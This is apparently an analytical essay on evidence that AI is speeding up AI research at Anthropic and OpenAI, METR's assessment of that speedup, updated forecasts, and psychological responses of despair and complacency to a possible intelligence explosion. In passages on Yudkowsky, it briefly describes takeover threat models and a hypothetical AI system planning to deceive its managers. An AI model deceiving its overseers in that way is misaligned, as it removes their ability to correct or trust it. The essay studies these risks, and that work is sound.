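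In another test, AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined running time, at a computing cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, a problem with small experiments that worries sceptics of a software explosion.

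Anthropic says that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals. To track Claude's judgement, the company picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's actual choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

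### Code, productivity and progress

A company can produce eight times as much code without its researchers getting eight times as much done. In a July note, METR (2026) worked out which combinations of faster coding and useful extra code would fit Anthropic's eightfold figure. It found two kinds, which can't be told apart from the code count alone. In the first, coding is at least 23 times faster but extra code isn't very useful, so researchers spend the time they save on other things. Someone who used to code for half the day would now code for about a sixth of it and have about two thirds more time for everything else. In the second, coding has sped up much less, but extra code is useful enough that researchers spend more of their day coding.

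In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes the company for not saying what the question was or how long people spent answering it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

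METR had good reason to doubt self-reports. In a trial in early 2025, it had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer with AI. The trial shows that people who had just done the work could be wrong even about whether AI had sped them up. It doesn't show how much AI helps programmers now, because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's.

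METR (2026) reported in February that when it tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some withheld tasks they would have hated to do by hand. One compared going without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If programmers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, a trial will underestimate the speedup, whereas self-reports may overestimate it.

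Even an accurate figure for researchers' productivity wouldn't show how fast AI is progressing. If coding takes 40% of a job and becomes eight times faster, the whole job becomes only about 1.5 times faster. Anthropic has already found that its people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. A fixed supply of chips would also slow progress. If chips make up two thirds of research spending, as Ho and Whitfill guessed, making every researcher four times as productive multiplies total research effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

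OpenAI likewise expected overall progress to rise by less than the measures it reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI's supply of chips had also grown. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

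### The critics' case

Some outside researchers rejected the conclusions Anthropic drew in June. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that the rise in AI-written code showed a helpful technology, not "a great leap" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). He said progress might or might not speed up, and he saw no cause for concern. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were all getting on a "hype train".

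The critics also had reason to be suspicious of the timing. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public a few days earlier, and investors had recently valued it at close to $1 trillion. A company in that position gains if people believe its product can build its own successor. By November it was making that argument directly to investors. In a video for the share sale, transcribed by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown said that supporting a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers months, and that Mythos had done it in three days with almost no human help.

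A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a figure wrong, and Anthropic itself had said that its eightfold rise in code overstated the productivity gain. But the critics were right in June that nobody outside the company had checked whether its models were improving faster as a result.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR checked, and published the result in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

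METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year before, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and the pace could be quite different on work that is harder to grade.

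The figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. An online explainer, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describes how the method places models and tests on a single scale, so a model can get a score without taking every test, much as chess ratings can compare players who have never met. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, analysts fit two straight lines to the scores over time and divide the later line's slope by the earlier one's.

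METR's main estimate of that ratio was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, with other causes playing a larger part in late 2025. This estimate rests on judgement and is the most disputed part of the assessment.

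The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's progress on the same kind of index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Nobody credited that jump to AI doing the research, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed about a year later, and that speedup may simply have come from the same kind of training. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, didn't speed up.

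A new training method raises the pace once, and progress then continues in a straight line at the new rate, whereas the line should keep getting steeper if AI is doing more and more of the research. The scores since late 2025 are too few and too noisy to show which explanation is right, though nostalgebraist reads them as roughly straight so far. METR may have had better evidence, since it also saw internal records of how the company trains its models.

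Readers can't judge that evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material. It reported no bottleneck that looked likely to stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

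Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold of "dramatic acceleration", which progress crosses when it runs at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and when AI is plausibly the reason. Whether the true figure is slightly below or above 2 therefore matters to the company. In the public version of an August document, it said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research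 right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed it. The company's own filing said only that it "may imminently" do so.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Later in November, OpenAI released a measure that doesn't depend on test questions. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. A model that always narrowed the next token to four equally likely options would have a perplexity of 4, and the loss is the logarithm of the perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that publishing the figures would help competitors but that the industry urgently needed shared safety measures.

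*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Based on standard scaling laws, Cotra and colleagues would have expected a slowdown.

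The change began only in early 2026 and may have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived in about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied a backlog of ideas using chips it already had. If gw is right, the steep fall should end when the backlog runs out. The commenter doesn't claim to know that this happened, but says METR should have considered it.

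Pretraining loss also doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but names three drawbacks to using it as the basis for a limit on AI development.

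The loss of OpenAI's recent models has departed from its old trend, but their scores on broad capability indexes have not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a hypothesis METR proposed in early December to explain the gap. Under this hypothesis, models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so a better-pretrained model might not score proportionately better on tests that allow a lot of writing. Until someone tests it, a sevenfold change in the rate at which loss falls can't be read as a sevenfold change in the pace of AI progress.

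### From acceleration to a forecast

These records quickly changed some forecasts. In August the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, reported that its expectations had hardly moved. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, it published a much more urgent update. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributed 80% of METR's doubling to AI and calculated an AI-driven speedup of about 1.7, which put Anthropic five months ahead of the fictional company in *AI 2027*.

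All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusions.

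The update doesn't independently confirm METR's finding, because it starts from METR's estimate. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause of the speedup, much of the case for the new dates also fails. But the finding surprised well-informed people. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

Tom Davidson, who had earlier helped to estimate the returns to software research, thinks people should have separated two conclusions they drew from METR's report. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he takes the report as strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence.

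Davidson divides the feedback into three steps. First, better models do more research work, and this step now looks much stronger to him than before. Second, the extra work has to increase total research effort even though chips are limited. A doubled pace rules out the view that a shortage of chips would prevent any large speedup, but it doesn't rule out a shortage that limits the speedup later, which he had always found more plausible. Third, the added effort has to produce better models. He thinks this step may also be somewhat stronger than he had believed, because some recent gains came from AI being easier to improve than expected.

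Good evidence shows that Anthropic's models are improving faster than before, and AI is probably part of the reason. An intelligence explosion requires more than that. In the growth model, a sudden increase in research effort speeds up progress whether r is above or below 1. Afterwards, the gains keep growing if r is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. To see which happens, researchers would need to watch several more rounds of improvement with the supply of chips held steady, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has done.

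## How the prospect leads to despair or to complacency

The evidence on speed leaves both a fast and a gradual takeoff possible, so people have to decide how to respond without knowing which is coming. Both despair and complacency can lead them to do nothing. Despair here means believing that the outcome will be bad and that nothing they do can change it. Complacency means believing, for whatever reason, that nobody needs to act now. Most explanations of these reactions come from general psychology or from argument, not from research on what people believe about AI.

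### Why the scenario is frightening

From the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from nuclear power to bicycles. The ratings varied mainly along two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread was highest for hazards that people couldn't control and that could kill many at once. Unfamiliarity was highest for hazards that were new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. Superintelligence wasn't on the lists, but it would probably have scored high on both dimensions.

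A fast takeoff might come without a clear warning, because weaker systems would have little time to go wrong first. The warnings so far have also been ambiguous. People disagree, for example, about what caused Anthropic's recent speedup.

People might also have only one chance to get it right. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that scientists usually have unlimited retries, and that he wouldn't call any of the problems he listed impossible if people had a hundred years and could keep trying. He worries about the "first critical try", the first time that a mistake would kill everyone. As an example, he says researchers built one mathematical function into neural networks for decades before they found that a much simpler one worked far better. He expects people to be using the equivalent of the old function on the first critical try. People who expect a gradual takeoff fear this less, because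 a gradual takeoff would allow more retries.

Nobody knows when an intelligence explosion might happen. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, wrote that AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could be one or two years away, or considerably further off. A student about to start ten years of medical training can't plan for both possibilities.

Finally, the leaders of a handful of companies choose what to train and when to release it, and outsiders often can't see the evidence behind those choices. In a 2022 post, Yudkowsky imagined a researcher telling managers that a system might be planning to deceive them. The managers ask what they can do, but nobody knows, and they carry on because the warning isn't certain and their rivals are close behind. Anyone who finds this scene believable will feel that their life depends on decisions they have no part in.

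### "If it is fast, nothing I do matters"

The argument for despair is that takeoff will be fast, that this will leave no time to make AI safe, and that one person's efforts are therefore pointless. The first premise is possible but not certain. Even among people who expect a fast takeoff, most think it is only probable, which leaves some chance that there will be more time.

The claim about time is also only partly right. A fast takeoff would leave little time after it began, but that makes the years before it matter more. If a law takes two years to pass and the takeoff lasts six months, the law can help only if someone starts working on it before the takeoff begins.

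The argument fails at this point because people who cannot make a good outcome likely may still be able to make it more likely. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a summary on LessWrong, describes how people make this mistake. When no available action has decent odds, they often do nothing instead of taking the best action they have. They might lie in bed depressed, or spend the salary from a technology job on short-term pleasures. The summary presents this as a fact of human psychology but cites no research for it.

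Despair can also come from a feeling that the technical problem is impossible. A commenter on *What would we do if alignment were futile?* answered that unsolved problems always look impossible, and quoted Lord Kelvin's claim that the influence of life on matter was infinitely beyond the reach of science. Kelvin was wrong, but perpetual motion really is impossible, so his mistake shows only that not knowing how to solve a problem is weak evidence that nobody can.

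### A worked example

Suppose someone gives a fast takeoff a 30% chance and a gradual one a 70% chance. A piece of safety work, such as a better test for hidden goals in AI systems, would cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point in a gradual takeoff, say from 20% to 19%. In a fast takeoff companies would have less time to use the test, so it would cut the risk by only 0.1 points. The overall cut is:

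0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.03 + 0.70 = 0.73 percentage points

The gradual case accounts for 0.70 of the 0.73 percentage points, so almost all of the benefit would remain even if the work achieved nothing in the fast case. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, a cut of 0.73 points would save about 58 million lives in expectation. If the work took ten thousand people, that would be almost 6,000 lives for each of them. The inputs are invented, and a real project might achieve far less, but the despairing argument is supposed to hold for any inputs.

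Changing the numbers shows when it does hold:

| Chance of a fast takeoff | Cut in risk if fast (points) | Cut in risk if gradual (points) | Overall cut (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −3 | 1 | −0.20 |

The work is still worth 0.11 points to someone who is 99% sure of a fast takeoff. Despair would be sound for someone who was certain both that a fast takeoff was coming and that the work would be useless in one, or for someone who thought no work could help at any speed. In the last row, the work backfires in a fast takeoff, perhaps because the test also helps companies build more powerful systems. That is a reason to choose different work, unless every option backfires.

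A benefit above zero can still be too small to justify the effort. In *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech about Yudkowsky's pessimism, Speyer points out that people sensibly wear seatbelts on short drives, although the chance of a serious crash is about one in a hundred million. At much lower odds, an appeal to enormous stakes starts to resemble "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens something so terrible that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. If humanity's odds were that bad, a person might reasonably prefer to enjoy the time left.

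Speyer doubts that anyone can be nearly certain of human extinction, because people's models of the future leave out so much. Suppose someone's best model gives humanity a 0.01% chance of survival. If there is a 10% chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case survival has a 50% chance, the overall chance of survival is about 5%, 500 times the model's estimate.

### Four reasons for not acting yet

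Some people dismiss an intelligence explosion as science fiction. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski made a well-known version of this case in a talk that Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) revisited. He called the fear of self-improving AI "somewhat silly, and full of unwarranted assumptions". He doesn't think intelligence is a single quantity that someone can increase, and he jokes that Stephen Hawking couldn't talk a cat into a carrier.

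The idea has roots in science fiction. Geraci's *Engineering Prophecies* notes that the roboticist Hans Moravec first published his forecast of superhuman machines in the magazine *Analog* in 1978. But where a forecast was published doesn't show whether it is right. H. G. Wells wrote about a time machine in 1895 and atomic bombs in 1914, and only the bombs turned out to be possible. Cegłowski's doubts about the assumptions are a better objection and need an answer on the merits. His joke about the cat is weaker, since people control cats well enough with closed doors and carriers. He also said that AI risk was "completely inaccessible to experiment", which is less true now that companies and outside groups measure how much AI speeds up its own development.

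**"It will be gradual, so we can fix it later."** This is the strongest of the four, and the worked example partly supports it. If people could postpone the work until a gradual takeoff had started and still get the full 1-point cut, waiting would lose only the 0.03 points from the fast case. But if waiting reduced the benefit in the gradual case from 1 point to 0.6, because research takes years or because laws are harder to pass once an industry is rich, it would lose 0.31 points, more than two fifths of the total. Even if takeoff is gradual, the harm from delay therefore depends on how quickly people could do the work later.

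The argument also depends on the extra time being long enough. A reader of *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's case, complained that it implicitly assumed a very fast takeoff. The reader thought this left a hole in MIRI's argument, even if humanity would almost certainly fail to fix things given two years of roughly human-level AI. Someone can consistently criticize the assumption of a fast takeoff and think a slower one would still be too quick.

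The hope that AI will itself solve the problem can lead to complacency. In *Success without dignity*, Holden Karnofsky, who has funded much of the research on AI risk, describes how humanity might survive without being especially competent. People would first build safe AI that was roughly as capable as a human, and those systems could then help with what came next. He grants that many readers will find this picture vague and wishful.

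The hope that AI will help with safety research has some support, since Anthropic's agents have already outperformed two human researchers on one safety problem that people had set up for them. But as a reason to do nothing, the argument is circular, because someone has to make the first AI helpers trustworthy before anyone can rely on their research. In a fast takeoff, the period when AI is good enough to help but not yet dangerous might last only weeks.

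In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, attacked the assumption that others are handling the problem. He counted about seven researchers on OpenAI's team for aligning more powerful systems, at a company of about 400 people. The research worried him even more, because little of it seemed to him to tackle the hardest parts of the problem. More people work on safety today, but even METR's influential assessment of Anthropic took very little staff time.

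It is a mistake to assume that because someone is working on the problem, enough people are. If everyone assumes this, nobody joins them. In a 1968 experiment, smoke began to enter a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. Only 10% did when two other people in the room, secretly working with the experimenters, ignored the smoke. The experiment involved a visible emergency lasting a few minutes, so it is only an analogy for AI.

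### Witte's theory of fear

People don't always reach these positions by reasoning. Fear appeals are messages that describe a threat to change what people believe or do. Scarier messages persuaded more people in some studies and backfired in others. In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, Witte (1992) proposed the extended parallel process model to explain the difference.

In the model, a person first judges the threat. The Communication Initiative, a network for people who work on public campaigns, summarises this as judging how serious the threat is and whether it can happen to them. If the threat seems low, the person ignores the message without considering its advice. If it seems high, the person becomes afraid and judges their efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they could do it.

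When threat and efficacy both seem high, people try to control the danger, usually by following the advice. When the threat seems high but efficacy low, they control their fear instead. According to ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide for health communicators, these people distance themselves emotionally from the risk or deny it. The Communication Initiative gives the example of an anti-smoking message that describes the threat but offers no help. Such a message is likely to work on non-smokers, who only have to avoid starting, but to fail with smokers, who may doubt that they can stop.

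An intelligence explosion looks like an extreme case of high threat and low efficacy. Everyone would be exposed, the harm could be total, and most people can't name anything useful they could do. The model would predict a lot of fear control. Some people would deny the threat, which they can easily do by calling it science fiction. Others might become fatalistic, since deciding that nothing can help lets them stop thinking about it. If so, denial and despair could have the same cause, and a more frightening description of the danger would make both worse.

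This prediction comes from theory, not from findings about AI. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) presents the model as an account of how people respond to health and environmental risks, and most experiments on fear appeals have been about health. The model also cannot show that any particular sceptic is secretly afraid. Many sceptics have looked at the arguments and found them weak, so they see little threat and have no fear to control.

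Perceived efficacy can also differ from real efficacy. Smokers who quit can notice that they have stopped coughing, but nobody can see a shift of less than one point in the risk of a catastrophe. A person might therefore accept every step of the calculation that gives 0.73 points and still feel powerless.

### Psychological distance

Some people may never become frightened. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman argue that things feel distant when they are far off in time or space, happen to other people, or are hypothetical. People think about distant things more abstractly, so they think of next year's holiday as a rest, but when the holiday is tomorrow they think about packing a suitcase.

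For most people an intelligence explosion is distant in nearly all these ways. It has no date, strangers would start it in data centres elsewhere, and it may never happen. Someone could therefore sincerely agree that AI might cause human extinction and still feel no urge to act. In Witte's model, by contrast, people push a threat away after it has frightened them. If the threat feels remote, more vivid and concrete descriptions might help. If people are already controlling their fear, vivid descriptions that offer no plausible action could make them push the threat further away. Both ideas are extrapolations from general theories, and the same audience may well contain people of both kinds.

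### "Death with Dignity"

The best-known text about despair over AI is Yudkowsky's post of 1 April 2022, which announced a new MIRI strategy called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve the problem of aligning AI with human aims, or even try very hard. Since he considered survival out of reach, he said people should help humanity "die with slightly more dignity".

He defined dignity in terms of the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, where the odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Each doubling of the odds earns one "bit" of dignity. Going from a 0.001% chance of survival to 0.002% earns one bit, and so does going from 50% to about 67%. Because a tiny increase in probability can count as much as a large one, people can make progress towards this goal even when they expect to lose.

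Probability and log odds rank plans in the same order when people apply them to the overall chance of survival, because a higher probability always means higher odds. But adding up bits of log odds separately for each scenario can mislead. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% in a fast takeoff adds a full bit, while raising it from 80% to 81% in a gradual one adds only about a tenth of a bit, although the increase in probability is ten times as large.

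Yudkowsky rejected giving up. When asked whether dignity meant accepting certain death and not fighting a hopeless battle, he answered "Don't be ridiculous", because that wouldn't improve the odds. He also warned against betting everything on an unlikely scheme on the grounds that "we're all dead anyways" if it fails. He thought people who reason this way rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Someone who makes three, each with a 10% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a 0.1% chance of being real.

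Many readers were unsure how seriously to take Yudkowsky's post, which was dated April Fool's Day. A colleague at MIRI explained, with his approval, that the title was a joke but the pessimism was sincere, and that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk. Readers also argued about what Yudkowsky meant by a "0%" chance of survival. Some took it as a very small number rounded down. They couldn't tell whether he meant one in a thousand or one in a hundred million, a difference that matters to anyone deciding whether to keep working.

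The main reply came from Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), he endorsed the strategy but rejected the slogan "dying with dignity", which most people associate with terminally ill patients ending their lives. He found it depressing and preferred "play to your outs", an expression from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game, and a good player works out what they are and plays as if one will come. Ladish told commenters that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation after hearing Yudkowsky say repeatedly that every plan would fail. He was sure the effect was real but didn't know how large it was.

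Commenters found problems with Ladish's slogan too. Magic players know which cards are in their deck, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive. Someone who wrongly believes that only one way is left may take terrible risks to pursue it, and it is much easier to invent a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem. Another commenter defended "dignity", arguing that people can often tell which of two plans is more dignified when they can't tell which makes death less likely. Ladish was confident only that the "dignity" slogan was bad for him.

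Yudkowsky's post doesn't recommend despair as defined here. He believes that the outcome will almost certainly be bad, but that the odds can still be changed. Even so, he describes an enormous threat and tells readers that almost nothing will work, a combination that leads to fear control in Witte's model. Counting progress in bits could be an attempt to raise readers' sense of efficacy, but they may not find gains on a logarithmic scale encouraging.

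### Amodei's charge against "doomerism"

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei called the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He also used "doomerism" more broadly, to mean thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He wrote that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that they demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He added that the subject became politically polarised, and that by 2025–2026 AI's opportunities, rather than its risks, were driving many political decisions.

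A belief in doom could make doom more likely if safety researchers gave up or if talented people never joined them. In the worked example, losing a tenth of the work might raise the chance of catastrophe by about 0.07 percentage points. That increase matters, but it would make the belief only weakly self-fulfilling. The effect would be stronger only if many people despaired and their work would have been decisive, and Amodei offers no evidence on either point. Yudkowsky and Soares, the most prominent pessimists, have not given up. They wrote a book to campaign for a worldwide halt.

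Amodei's other explanation, that alarmism produced a backlash, is plausible, but he describes it as an impression. Commercial interests and competition with China could have produced the same political shift. He isn't complacent himself, and thinks the world was considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than in 2023.

Later in the essay, Amodei writes that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is fundamentally untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. Some readers replied that this was itself doomerism, about international agreements instead of technology. Their objection has some force, because a belief that no government will ever agree to slow down could also be self-fulfilling, even though Amodei, like Yudkowsky, gives reasons for his view.

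### A secular apocalypse

Before Amodei used the word "quasi-religious", Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, had compared forecasts of superhuman AI with early Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) finds three elements in both: a feeling of being out of place in the world, a longing for a heavenly new one, and a transformation of human beings so that they can live in it. Moravec and Kurzweil are dissatisfied with this world because people learn slowly and then die. Their new world is one of computation, which people enter by copying their minds into machines.

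Geraci's main subjects were optimists, although Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, list Good's intelligence explosion among the movement's early sources and note that many people now interpret AI with human extinction in mind. But a prophecy in which the righteous live forever is very different from one in which everybody dies, and in this respect Kurzweil is closer to the Book of Revelation than Yudkowsky is.

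The comparison with religious belief in an apocalypse is most useful for explaining passivity. Geraci (2010) notes in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that God has fixed the ending in the ancient texts, and that Moravec and Kurzweil give evolution and technological progress a similar role. Someone who thinks the ending is fixed has no reason to act, whether they expect it to be good or bad. The student essay *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* gives the example of many evangelical Christians who don't worry about climate change because they expect the world to end soon.

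Some critics go further and treat the resemblance to religion as evidence against the forecasts. Cegłowski called the fear of AI "Religion 2.0". The student essay argues that hidden religious narratives lead Ord to overrate the danger of AI compared with other risks such as climate change. In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci writes that the parallels cast doubt on the likelihood of transcendent machines, since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. But he grants that Moravec and Kurzweil argue from measurable technical progress, which he considers at least more promising than a vision in the night.

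The standard reply is that where an idea came from doesn't determine whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring because it explained their experiments. Likewise, someone might believe in an intelligence explosion because they long for immortality or miss the church they grew up in, but that has no bearing on whether the returns to software research are high enough to produce one.

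The number or fame of a belief's supporters is weaker evidence for it if many of them believe it because it satisfies an emotional need. The same is true of people who dismiss the idea of an intelligence explosion because they find it comforting to think that life will go on as before. The record of failed prophecies is a good reason to demand strong evidence, but most of those prophets had no mechanism that anyone could test. People also used the language of Revelation to describe nuclear war, which was a real danger.

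## What surveys and interviews show about experts

Since 2012, researchers have repeatedly asked AI experts and professional forecasters how fast a takeoff would be, how likely a catastrophe is and whether AI development should slow down. The typical respondent considers an intelligence explosion possible but doesn't expect one. People who work at the leading AI companies or in AI safety take the idea more seriously than other researchers. Small changes to a question can greatly affect the answers.

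### Direct questions about speed

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013. Respondents were asked to suppose that AI could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, then to estimate how likely it was that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%. A fast takeoff lasts no more than about a year, so the two-year median implies that the typical respondent gave it at most a 10% chance.

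Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people, but only 170 replied. Participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) gave medians of 15% and 90%, while those who replied from among the hundred most-cited living AI authors gave 5% and 50%. The conference participants supplied 72 of the 170 replies, partly because they were more than twice as likely to respond as the most-cited authors. They also knew who was asking, since Müller and Bostrom had hosted the conferences. Without this group, the thirty-year median would have been between 50% and 60%.

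The largest survey to ask about an explosion came a decade later. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Several of the survey's authors work at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that studies the future of AI. They set a higher bar for human-level AI, namely machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three questions dealt with what would happen after that:

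| Claim | Median answer |
|---|---|
| If AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years | "Even chance" (41–60%) |
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically worldwide | 20% within 2 years, 80% within 30 |
| AI becomes vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 |

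Grace and colleagues asked whether an argument was broadly correct, so the first answer should not be read as a 50% chance of a fast takeoff. The argument is conditional, and someone can accept it while doubting that AI will ever do nearly all research. It also allows almost five years for the speedup. The 10% in the last row is much closer to an estimate for a fast takeoff, and it matches the figure from 2012–13.

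Between 2016 and 2023, the only one of these medians to change was the probability of AI being vastly better than humans within thirty years, which rose from 50% to 60%. Researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023. In the year after ChatGPT's release, they therefore moved their forecast for human-level AI thirteen years earlier, but most did not change what they expected to follow it. The 2023 answers are now out of date because they predate AI agents that do research.

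### Forecasting panels

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters about the feedback that would drive an intelligence explosion. They questioned eight people with experience of AI research or of forecasting AI, and ten "superforecasters", people with some of the best records in forecasting competitions. They asked whether AI would make as much progress in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. If a company doubles the computing power it uses for training and also finds a method that needs half as much for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold.

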